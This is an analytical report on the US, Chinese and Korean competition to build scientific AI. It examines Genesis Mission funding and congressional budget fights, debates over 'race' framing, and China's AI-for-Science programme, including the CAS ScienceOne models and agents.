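# Competition among frontier AI developers and the US, Chinese and Korean race to build advanced scientific AI

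## What scientific AI is and who is competing to build it

Scientific AI is artificial intelligence that produces research results. Examples include models that predict the shapes of proteins and systems that plan and run experiments. The governments of the United States, China and South Korea fund it, as do frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train general AI models at or near the highest current capability. These developers compete to show that their models can do research. Chinese officials call the field AI for Science, or AI4S, a name that others have adopted.

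The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Many of those papers only mention AI, so the count is a crude measure of the field's growth and a poor guide to how much AI has discovered.

### Three kinds of scientific AI

The oldest kind is the specialised model, which learns from one type of scientific data to make one type of prediction. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of building blocks. Determining a structure in the laboratory can take months or years. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with the protein designer David Baker. AlphaFold depended on an archive of protein structures that scientists had built up over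 decades, largely with public money. Republic of Science's *AI for Science*, an essay from a science-policy newsletter, argues from this example that companies rarely generate their own scientific datasets and rely on public ones. According to Stanford HAI, universities and government laboratories build most specialised models, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI.

General models, the kind used in chatbots, can also help with research. In Google's AI Co-scientist, several copies of a general model propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and draft experiments. Human scientists decide what to test. Laboratory experiments have supported the system's suggestions in three areas of biomedicine.

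An agent carries out the research steps itself. In 2025 the AI Scientist-v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, developed an idea, ran the computer experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference, and this work needed no laboratory. Automating chemistry or biology is harder because AI can propose drug molecules far faster than anyone can test them, and clinical trials still take years. Mathematics mostly avoids this bottleneck because a computer can check a proof line by line.

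### Why governments want it

Governments usually say they are pursuing scientific AI for growth. The Trump administration hopes to double the productivity of American science within ten years through the Genesis Mission, its national programme for AI in research, according to Asia Today's *日, AI판 맨하탄계획인 美‘제네시스 미션’ 첫 해외 파트너*. Beijing's 2025 "AI Plus" plan, available in translation from Republic of Science, similarly aims to use AI to speed up both new discoveries ("from 0 to 1") and their conversion into products ("from 1 to N"). It singles out biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks.

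The US Energy Department, which oversees the country's nuclear warheads and much of its physics research, has listed 26 research challenges for AI. ZDNet Korea's *美, AI로 제조·양자·바이오·원자력 등 '슈퍼가속' 한다* reports that they include fusion, the design and licensing of nuclear plants, materials for defence, nuclear forensics and biotechnology. The public would probably notice success first in medicine.

The remaining reason applies only to AI. A system that can do research can help build its own successor by writing training code and helping to design chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how each improvement might speed up the next, and think today's coding agents are arguably an early stage of this process. Anyone who believes this has a motive to lead now, since a small lead could grow into a very large one. Two law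 professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), are more sceptical in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks, so that a rival soon catches up once its own systems start to improve themselves.

### The developers

Four American companies matter most in this competition. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and in 2025 it moved its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, to run its science projects. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and AlphaFold. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its founders were OpenAI researchers who left because they were alarmed by the pace of progress there, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Meta, which owns Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download.

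The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model four months earlier. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen, which users have downloaded more than 700 million times. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, with over 100 million daily users. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and earns most of its revenue by installing them on customers' own machines. MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from sales abroad. The business figures come from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who has worked in technology for 35 years across the two countries.

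South Korea's developers are smaller: the search company Naver with HyperCLOVA X, LG AI Research with EXAONE, the phone operator SK Telecom with A.X, and the start-up Upstage with Solar. In early 2026 The Korea Herald judged that the country had no globally dominant model of its own, despite its strength in semiconductors. The government is backing domestic models with a 4.7 trillion won programme. That is more than the whole Korean AI market in 2025, which the newspaper put at 3.4 trillion won.

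### Compute, export controls, open weights and distillation

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. More compute generally produces a better model. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make a large share of them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. China's advantage is electricity. According to Graylin, the country adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

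Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence, to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. The Trump administration later loosened the policy by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip there. Beijing then required Chinese companies to seek approval before buying it, and in spring 2026 remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had not sold any. Graylin accepts that the controls have held Chinese chipmakers back for now, but thinks they have also pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models and domestic hardware.

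A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. National borders therefore do little to limit who can build on these models. ChemAgents, a robotic chemist from the University of Science and Technology of China and its partners, runs on Meta's Llama, and the American software company Cursor built one of its coding models on Moonshot's Kimi. In the year to November 2025, Chinese models accounted for 17% of new open-model downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and American models for 15.8%. The Korea Herald, citing a study by Hugging Face and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that this was the first time China had led on this measure.

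A company can distil a stronger model, even one whose weights are secret, by sending it a great many questions and training its own model to reproduce the answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Beijing rejects such American allegations as unfounded, according to Khaama Press' *China warks against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. Graylin argues that practically every laboratory distils and that the Chinese ones are easier to catch. An American company that hosts a closed model can watch the traffic, whereas a Chinese company that has released its weights cannot see who uses them. This is a fair point about detection, but it does not excuse the use of fake accounts.

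### Three contests under one name

People who speak of "the AI race" usually run together three contests with different prizes.

AI companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and their closest rivals are often from their own country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks) is between mostly American companies. According to Graylin, Chinese laboratories also compete with one another to survive, and they publish model weights for commercial reasons, Alibaba to sell cloud services and DeepSeek to attract talent. Graylin adds that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it sees a critical national interest, and that it has recently pressed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

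States compete for security, industrial strength and a say in the rules. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, argued in April 2026 that America must not fall behind China in AI-enabled discovery (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The rivalry extends to diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based there. By August, Washington was reportedly going to warn the countries behind its own AI statement against joining incompatible initiatives (News, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). South Korea is more concerned with avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers than with coming first. It sees a sovereign model, one built under national control, as insurance against that dependence.

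State programmes also compete with companies, including companies from their own country. In August 2026 the US Energy Department announced a family of open-weight models for science, described in Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all want scientists to use their models instead. But the department plans to develop its models with companies, and Gil himself complains of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing. "Contest" may therefore be too strong a word for this relationship. The companies have most of the compute and the best general models, while the state has laboratories, data and money for research that no investor would fund.

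Evidence about one of these contests does not apply to the others. For example, if OpenAI proves a theorem before Google does, the United States gains no more on China than it would have if Google had proved it first.

### Timeline

Transformer's history supplies most of the dates up to July 2025.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of world leadership by 2030.
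- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a month before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1, its first reasoning model.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 on the day that President Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- July 2025: The White House publishes "Winning the Race", a plan with over 90 federal actions by the count in Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*.
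- November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission.
- December 2025: China opens an automated research platform on SCNet, its national supercomputer network, according to Mondo's *Kinezi pustili u rad AI megamrežu i pretekli Ameriku*.
- July 2026: 29 countries sign the Shanghai agreement on AI cooperation.
- August 2026: The US Energy Department starts its open-weight science models.
- November 2026: A year into the Genesis Mission, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

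### The dispute over the word "race"

Some scholars think the word "race" itself does damage. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three sets of dangers: those of race rhetoric, which arise even if nobody is racing; those of an actual race, in which developers have an incentive to cut corners; and those of somebody winning. In their view, the rhetoric also "reflects real shifts in strategy", among them China's national ambitions and the competition for a limited pool of researchers.

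Arbel and Tokson explain how the word "race" could have such effects. Each government reads the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests more in response, which then serves as further evidence of a race. At home, the word also serves as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China by out-innovating it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies also invoked the race early on. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

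The critics also doubt that China is running the race that Americans describe. Transformer points out that the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues also find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". These critics are less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the study behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him on who promotes the race narrative. China's foreign ministry sides with them. Its spokesperson insists in Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, but this is a claim about how things ought to be, and the government's own plan aims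 at world leadership by 2030.

Several writers who reject the arms-race label or criticise American strategy still say there is a competition over AI. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“*, deny that this is a classic arms race but say a competition over AI is clearly recognisable. Graylin, a critic of American strategy, calls the competition with China real. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, considers competition between nations inevitable and objects only to the arms-race framing. Despite their paper's title, Arbel and Tokson describe "an ongoing competition" without a finish line.

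Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the countries are competing for. The critics' best arguments count against a race to AGI that one country wins permanently. Competition in scientific AI doesn't require a permanent winner, so someone who accepts that Beijing is not pursuing superintelligence can still expect it to compete hard over fusion or new drugs. People still disagree about whether trying to win is wise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a healthy lead could give it time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes the Chinese government would not respond and the American government would choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

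## US government spending on scientific AI

The US government's main programme in this competition is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the Energy Secretary responsible for the work, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, who spent more than two decades at IBM before becoming the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the programme. The department is well suited to run it because its 17 national laboratories have supercomputers, particle accelerators and decades of measurements.

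Trump compared the effort with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. But an executive order cannot provide new funding, and much of the work in this one is "subject to available appropriations", so the programme started with money the agencies already had.

### The platform and the 26 challenges

The largest engineering task is the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models and laboratories where robots can run experiments. AI agents would use these to explore possible designs, evaluate results and automate the steps in between. The order gave the department 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem.

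The department has since unveiled the platform. It gives grant holders agent software, companies' AI models and supercomputer time, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Work on the data is further behind. Teams have brought hundreds of datasets up to a common standard, but Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a "huge amount of effort" remains, because an AI system needs more than a downloadable file.

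Most of the 26 research challenges grew out of the laboratories' existing projects, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by IFP, a think tank that broadly supports the programme. Some are precise, such as delivering nuclear reactors twice as fast and more than halving their operating costs. Others, such as predicting the water supply for energy production, building data centres faster or digitising old nuclear records, are useful but much less ambitious than the Manhattan Project. IFP points out that that project had one goal, and wants the department to choose far fewer than 26. Instead, the National Institutes of Health added six biomedical challenges in July 2026, including childhood cancer and the causes of chronic disease. Congress will struggle to judge whether Genesis has worked unless each challenge has a numerical target, and the overall aim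 of doubling scientific productivity is even harder to measure.

### How one project works

The money funds projects such as AXIS, which aims to extract rare-earth elements from American sources more efficiently. The University of Illinois leads the project, with help from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Rare-earth elements are metals used in magnets and electronics, and they are hard to separate because they are so similar.

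The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* describes a plan to design molecules that bind one kind of rare-earth ion and release it in response to an electric signal. Chemical language models, which learn from written representations of molecules much as a chatbot learns from text, propose candidate molecules. Researchers then test these molecules with laboratory experiments and neutron measurements.

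The platform is supposed to close the gap between those two steps. Gil described the general pattern to a House committee in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. A scientist asks a question, and the software books time on a supercomputer, waits for the calculation, analyses the result and starts an experiment. The outcome then feeds into the next round. With AXIS, a simulation could discard weak candidates before anyone made them, and each failed molecule would improve the next set of proposals. Somebody still has to make and measure the rest, so the gain depends on how many bad candidates the models can rule out.

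Other projects use AI for narrower tasks. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will train fast approximations of slow physics simulations so that operators of its SPARC fusion device can plan the next pulse from the control room. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) mentions an AI assistant that helps tune an isotope separator and should free hundreds of research hours a year. The Department of Energy calls all of this "Super Intelligence", a misleading name for tools with such specific uses.

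### What the figures count

Officials and journalists have linked at least six large sums to Genesis. These sums overlap, so adding them would count some dollars more than once.

| Date | Amount | What it counts | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $265 million | Funds for AI in Trump's 2025 budget law | New |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Datasets, models and a shared cloud, largely at national laboratories | Mostly existing budgets |
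| March 2026 | $293 million | A call for project proposals | Mostly existing budgets |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Pledges by about 15 agencies | Grants, future funding, data and facilities |
| October 2026 | $434 million | The Energy Department's first-year spending, with 297 projects | Mostly existing budgets |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Companies' compute, model access and tokens | In kind |

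The $265 million is the clearest case of new federal money. It consists of $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. IFP traces most of the money for the December awards and the March call to the department's regular annual budget, including work that its Office of Science already funded, and to money that laboratories set aside for their own research. Even if all $265 million had gone into them, it would have covered less than half of their combined $613 million.

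Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that the department merely "recolored" the $320 million as Genesis funding. In his breakdown, $79 million went to SciDAC, a long-running programme for scientific computing, and $16 million to DIII-D, an existing fusion experiment in San Diego. The shared cloud received $40 million and a consortium for building scientific models $30 million. These four items make up only about half of the total, so the breakdown shows only that some of the money was old.

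The Department of Energy offered $293 million for Genesis Mission projects. Small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams get more for three years, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. The department says the call drew the largest response to any funding opportunity in its history. In July it chose 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest project, at $60 million, is meant to make nuclear plants cheaper to build and run.

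In October the Department of Energy added 12 large projects worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six small ones. This brought its count of first-year projects to 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The $434 million figure comes from Science News, as reported in UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. It presumably covers only the project grants, because the $320 million and the $159 million together exceed it.

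It is too early to judge what these grants have produced, because even the first nine-month projects will run into spring 2027. Gil said in October that the teams with large awards had "already demonstrated what is possible". That was only eleven weeks after the July selections, so any such demonstration must rest largely on earlier work.

The $5 billion for the Genesis Mission covers the whole government. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the agencies' contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Skinner (2026) wrote that the mission's first 278 projects would share up to $5 billion, but MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* puts their funding at $293 million, which fits the size of the grants.

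Skinner's list of individual pledges is more reliable than his total for the projects. The National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely, $83 million for data centres and planning grants, and $100 million for building datasets. The Department of War expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. These pledges total about $2.1 billion, but well over half of that depends on a 2027 budget that Congress has not passed.

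### What the companies give

The companies' $2.5 billion includes compute, model access and tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. The total has grown quickly from the just over $800 million in partner commitments given in a July announcement listed on the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) page.

OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) describes the company's share of the contributions. OpenAI promised about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding agent, and put $3 million of model use into two research campaigns, one of them a search for better superconductors. It will also let participating researchers buy up to $10 million of usage for $2.5 million. Researchers would still pay 25% of the price, so taxpayers may end up paying OpenAI. Counting only the discount on that usage, the contributions with a stated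 price are worth at most $14.5 million, less than 1% of the companies' $2.5 billion total. Others have no stated price, such as early access to new models and a specialised biology model, but unless these are very valuable, other companies must account for nearly all of the total.

In return for their contributions, members of the Genesis consortium, which has grown to about 70 organisations, get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. A company also benefits when thousands of scientists learn to work with its products. The contributions still have value to a laboratory that would otherwise have to buy them, but the laboratory can't use model access to pay a graduate student or repair an accelerator.

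Politics can also interrupt these partnerships. Anthropic was among the first 24 partners, but by March 2026 the department no longer listed it. The company had entered a dispute with the Department of Defense in late February, and the Trump administration had banned its technology across the government. Anthropic challenged the ban in court.

### What Congress has done

In April 2026 the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate Genesis and support three AI supercomputers. Two accounts describe this as existing money, but they differ on its source. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, reports that the department planned to take it from funds that a Biden-era law had set aside for hydrogen energy. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*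 describes it as a reallocation from the Office of Science.

The same request would have cut the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, by 13%. Biological and environmental research would have lost 54% of its funding. The request would even have cut computing research, which Genesis depends on.

Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion, but not Genesis itself. The House bill left the new office unfunded but gave the Office of Science about $8.53 billion, nearly $1.4 billion more than the administration had requested. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists more support for AI, including Genesis, within that sum. The committee also asked for details of the programme's costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), the society of earth and space scientists. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration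 of Genesis Mission platform this year* reports that Gil had declined to give a total cost in February.

The Senate committee's draft, released in November, would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices. The difference between this ceiling and the $1.2 billion is not simply a cut, because the two figures cover different things. Congress seems willing to fund Genesis through established offices but not to give the administration a new office.

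Neither bill has become law. As of 30 November, Congress had completed none of its 12 annual spending bills, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A stopgap law keeps the Energy Department at its 2026 funding level until 11 December. In early December lawmakers had still not agreed on what would follow, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House has proposed one that could last until 31 March. In *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), the law firm Akin lists several exceptions the White House wants attached, including money for missile defence, submarines and NASA's Moon programme, but Genesis is not among them.

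A long stopgap would leave the decision to the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Gil has prepared for this by seeking support from both parties. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said that Genesis needs its own bipartisan law and more money for research if it is to outlast the current administration.

### Did the money come from other research?

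When the department created its AI and fusion offices in November 2025, before Genesis began, Cho reported that scientists feared it would carve them out of the Office of Science. Lockwood later made a similar argument about the $293 million in grant money. As he understands it, the department took the money from its other offices' research budgets, labelled it Genesis and made those offices compete to win it back.

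Two articles from Granted AI, which sells software to grant applicants, go further. Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their 2026 budgets would fall by about a third, although Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding roughly steady. Griffin (2026), in *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, put the total diverted at nearly 10% of the office's $8.4 billion, which would be more than $800 million. That figure looks too high, because the December awards and the March call total only $613 million, and some of that came from elsewhere.

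Gil rejected the accusation when Zhang interviewed him in November. The most natural defence is that a grant for AI-assisted fusion research is still a grant for fusion research. This works well for programmes such as SciDAC and DIII-D, because nobody lost any money if the department only changed the label. It works less well for the project grants, which came with new conditions. Applicants had to use AI and, according to Lockwood, essentially had to bring in an industrial partner.

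*Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes how Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, benefited from Genesis. In January he heard that the government was ending the programme behind a grant he wanted to renew. He then won Genesis money because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes. A colleague with an equally good project that had no use for AI could not have done so.

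Genesis therefore seems to have redirected existing research money towards AI, but a vendor's blog is not enough evidence that it took a third of nuclear physics funding.

### How far China explains the spending

In the executive order, Trump declared that America is "in a race for global technology dominance", though the text never names China. Kratsios (2026) warned in July, in the White House document *Science: A New Golden Age*, that "global competitors are racing to challenge our leadership". Liu reported that in April Gil cited China's pace as an argument for more money from Congress. Patrick McCray, a historian of science interviewed by Riddle, found less about fighting disease in Trump's letter to his science adviser than in the one Franklin Roosevelt wrote in 1944. McCray also thinks the administration's language puts much more emphasis on getting ahead.

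Several of the stated motives do not depend on competition with China. Kratsios argues that scientific productivity has slowed although spending has grown, and that drug approvals have stagnated despite large increases in biomedical funding. He adds that researchers often spend half their time on paperwork. Cheaper electricity and the clean-up of nuclear waste are also domestic aims. The Biden administration had already proposed an AI-for-science programme, FASST, which never got past the planning stage. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the programme as a bet that AI can speed up research as well as a bid for American leadership.

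The administration's spending is a better test of its motives than anyone's statements about them. It asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, and on the day it announced the $5 billion for Genesis, Kratsios said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. If fear of China determined the size of the research budget, one would expect the budget to grow. Kratsios' document puts federal research and development at about $200 billion a year. The Energy Department's $434 million is roughly 0.2% of that, and American companies spend more than three times the federal total.

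Domestic politics explains much of the pattern better than rivalry does. The administration wanted to take money from climate research and perhaps from Biden's hydrogen programme, both of which it already opposed. Rivalry probably explains why AI, quantum computing and chips escaped the worst of the cuts, and why the challenges include reducing dependence on foreign minerals. It might also have prevented deeper cuts, and the budget figures can't rule that out. But so far it has changed what the government funds more than it has changed the total amount of funding.

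Competition may have more influence on the pace of the work. When lawmakers asked Gil in December 2025 about the dangers of uncontrolled AI agents and of adversaries copying the models, he promised strong protection but said the only way he could see Genesis failing was by moving too slowly. His teams use AI to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. The executive order sets detailed requirements for classified data, cybersecurity and the vetting of users, but it does not require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities before scientists use them.

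## China's programme of AI for Science

China was organising research around AI years before the Genesis Mission began, but no single office leads its programme the way the Energy Department leads the US one. Ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), city governments and companies close to the state each run part of it.

### From one institute to a national plan

According to Goodrich (2026), *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy*, the mathematician E Weinan coined the term "AI for Science" in 2018. China's first research institute for the subject opened in Beijing in 2021. In March 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation, which gives grants for basic research, launched a joint initiative on AI-driven research. The industry and finance ministries followed in 2024 with a plan for a national data centre on new materials. Goodrich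 writes that scientists led the programme at first and officials later bureaucratised it.

Cities also made their own plans. In January 2025 Beijing's government published a draft action plan for 2025–2027, *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, which proposed to move research from "workshops", where each group builds its own tools, to shared platforms. It set modest targets of serving at least 100 organisations and producing eight model applications by 2027.

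The "AI Plus" plan made AI for Science national policy in August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) lists science and technology first among six fields that AI should transform. The State Council is China's cabinet, so the plan binds every ministry and province. Its headline targets are for adoption of smart devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, not whether it leads to scientific discoveries.

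Funding and hardware began to follow in 2026. The government's annual work report made very large computing clusters a priority under AI Plus. In April, Sugon, a hardware maker with strong ties to CAS, announced a cluster for scientific AI in Zhengzhou. It has 60,000 chips of six Chinese designs, and the company considers its overall performance equal to the world's best, according to the Henan government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). The number of chips is a poor guide to performance, because one chip can be many times faster than another. Beijing's city government has since issued a plan for 2026–2028 with 18 tasks, including autonomous laboratories, according to its *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026).

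The best evidence of what the central government wants to fund is a 2026 call for projects under its main AI research programme, 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. The call is for up to 43 projects, all on AI for science. Up to 18 will build research agents for nine areas, including drug discovery, crop breeding and high-energy physics. Most of the others will prepare scientific data, and two will build storage and software for combined supercomputing and AI centres, partly so that scientific programs can run on Chinese chips. Within two years, the agents must succeed at 95% of their tasks, raise research efficiency by at least 200%, attract 30,000 users and achieve five scientific breakthroughs. These targets are more specific than most of the Genesis challenges, but nobody has defined a breakthrough, and a quota of five will tempt teams to call ordinary results breakthroughs.

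The call also reserves three places for teams competing to make scientific AI more trustworthy. Their software should catch at least 90% of invented citations, flag infeasible experiments and detect tampering with outside tools. These requirements protect researchers from bad science, but the call, like the Genesis order, does not require anyone to test whether an agent could help a malicious user make a weapon.

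### ScienceOne

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) began preparing its own system, ScienceOne, in October 2023 and had more than 200 people from six institutes working on it by early 2025, according to project slides (中国科学院, 2025). It released the first tools that spring and the underlying model in July 2025. Twelve institutes had contributed by then, according to CAS's *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025).

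The system uses a language model to read and reason about requests, and several specialist models to handle data that are hard to describe in words, such as spectra (the patterns of light that molecules absorb) or the air pressure over the surface of a train. For other tasks, it draws on a large collection of scientific software, including outside tools such as DeepMind's AlphaFold and Microsoft's materials generator MatterGen.

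CAS built the language model by further training existing models. The team offers it in three sizes through ScienceOne-AI, its account on model-sharing sites. The versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters are based on Alibaba's Qwen3, and the version with 671 billion is based on DeepSeek-R1. The team trained them on material that progressed from high-school to graduate level.

In the academy's own tests, the smallest version averaged 65.2 across a range of science benchmarks, against 56.7 for the Qwen model of the same size. The largest averaged 72.3, barely above the May 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 (71.1) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (70.2). These results suggest that scientific training helped a small model a lot but a strong one very little. This fits a warning that E Weinan gave at a Beijing congress in August 2026. *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research*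 (Chen, 2026) reports E's view that adding scientific abilities to general models piece by piece cannot solve hard problems in basic science, and that research needs models with a different architecture. E is not a neutral judge, since E's institute in Beijing is building a competing infrastructure.

Two agents are built on the model. One searches 170 million papers and drafts literature reviews. CAS says it does in 20 minutes what used to take three to five days, and its preliminary assessment rates the drafts as close to a graduate student's. The other agent chooses among more than 300 scientific programs. In *智能科研平台ScienceOne发布*, 陆 gives the example of a researcher who asks it to complete a protein sequence. The model identifies the type of task and calls the right specialist software.

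CAS described a more capable agent in *S1-NexusAgent* (2026). If a biologist asks how a mutation makes a tumour resistant to a drug, one component turns the question into a list of goals, and another picks a few relevant tools from thousands. A planner then drafts an outline and hands out one sub-task at a time. For each sub-task, a coding agent writes a program, runs it in an isolated environment, reads the output and tries again until it succeeds or further attempts seem pointless. It returns only a short summary to the planner, which decides whether to continue, change course or stop. Afterwards, a critic grades the whole run and, if it was good, saves it as a procedure for later use.

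Separating planning from coding keeps the agent from losing track of the original question during a long series of failed attempts. The agent's performance depends heavily on the underlying model. On Biomni-Eval1, a set of biomedical research tasks, it scored 76.1% with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 61.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The best earlier agent had scored 66.9%, so the Chinese framework set a record only with an American model. The team also trained its own small coding model on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

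In April 2026 the academy expanded the system into ScienceOne 100, which has eight models for separate fields and more than 2,000 tools. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026) reports that over 50 CAS institutes use it. This is evidence of wide distribution, but the figure doesn't measure how many people at each institute use the system.

The newest model, *S1-Omni* (2026), is a partial step towards the different architecture that E wants. A chatbot has to write its answer as text, even when the answer is a molecule's shape. In S1-Omni, a shared language-and-image model reads the request and emits a hidden signal that selects one of several output modules, including ones for numbers, three-dimensional protein coordinates and images. It beat both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16 of 18 tests of how the body absorbs, processes and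 reacts to drugs. That is a weak comparison, because those two are general chatbots and S1-Omni's developers trained it for this kind of prediction. It matched or beat specialised models on only some tests. CAS has published the weights, so other laboratories can check these results.

### The agent on the supercomputing network

SCNet is a national network that joins more than 30 supercomputing centres and lets users rent time on any of them through one service. It opened in Tianjin in April 2024. A consortium guided by the science and industry ministries runs it, and explained its purpose that month in a white paper, 超算互联网联合体's *超算互联网白皮书* (2024). China had topped the world ranking of supercomputers 11 times, but foreign restrictions threatened further progress. The consortium therefore wanted China to stop aiming for the fastest machine and to lead in what people achieve with the machines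 they have.

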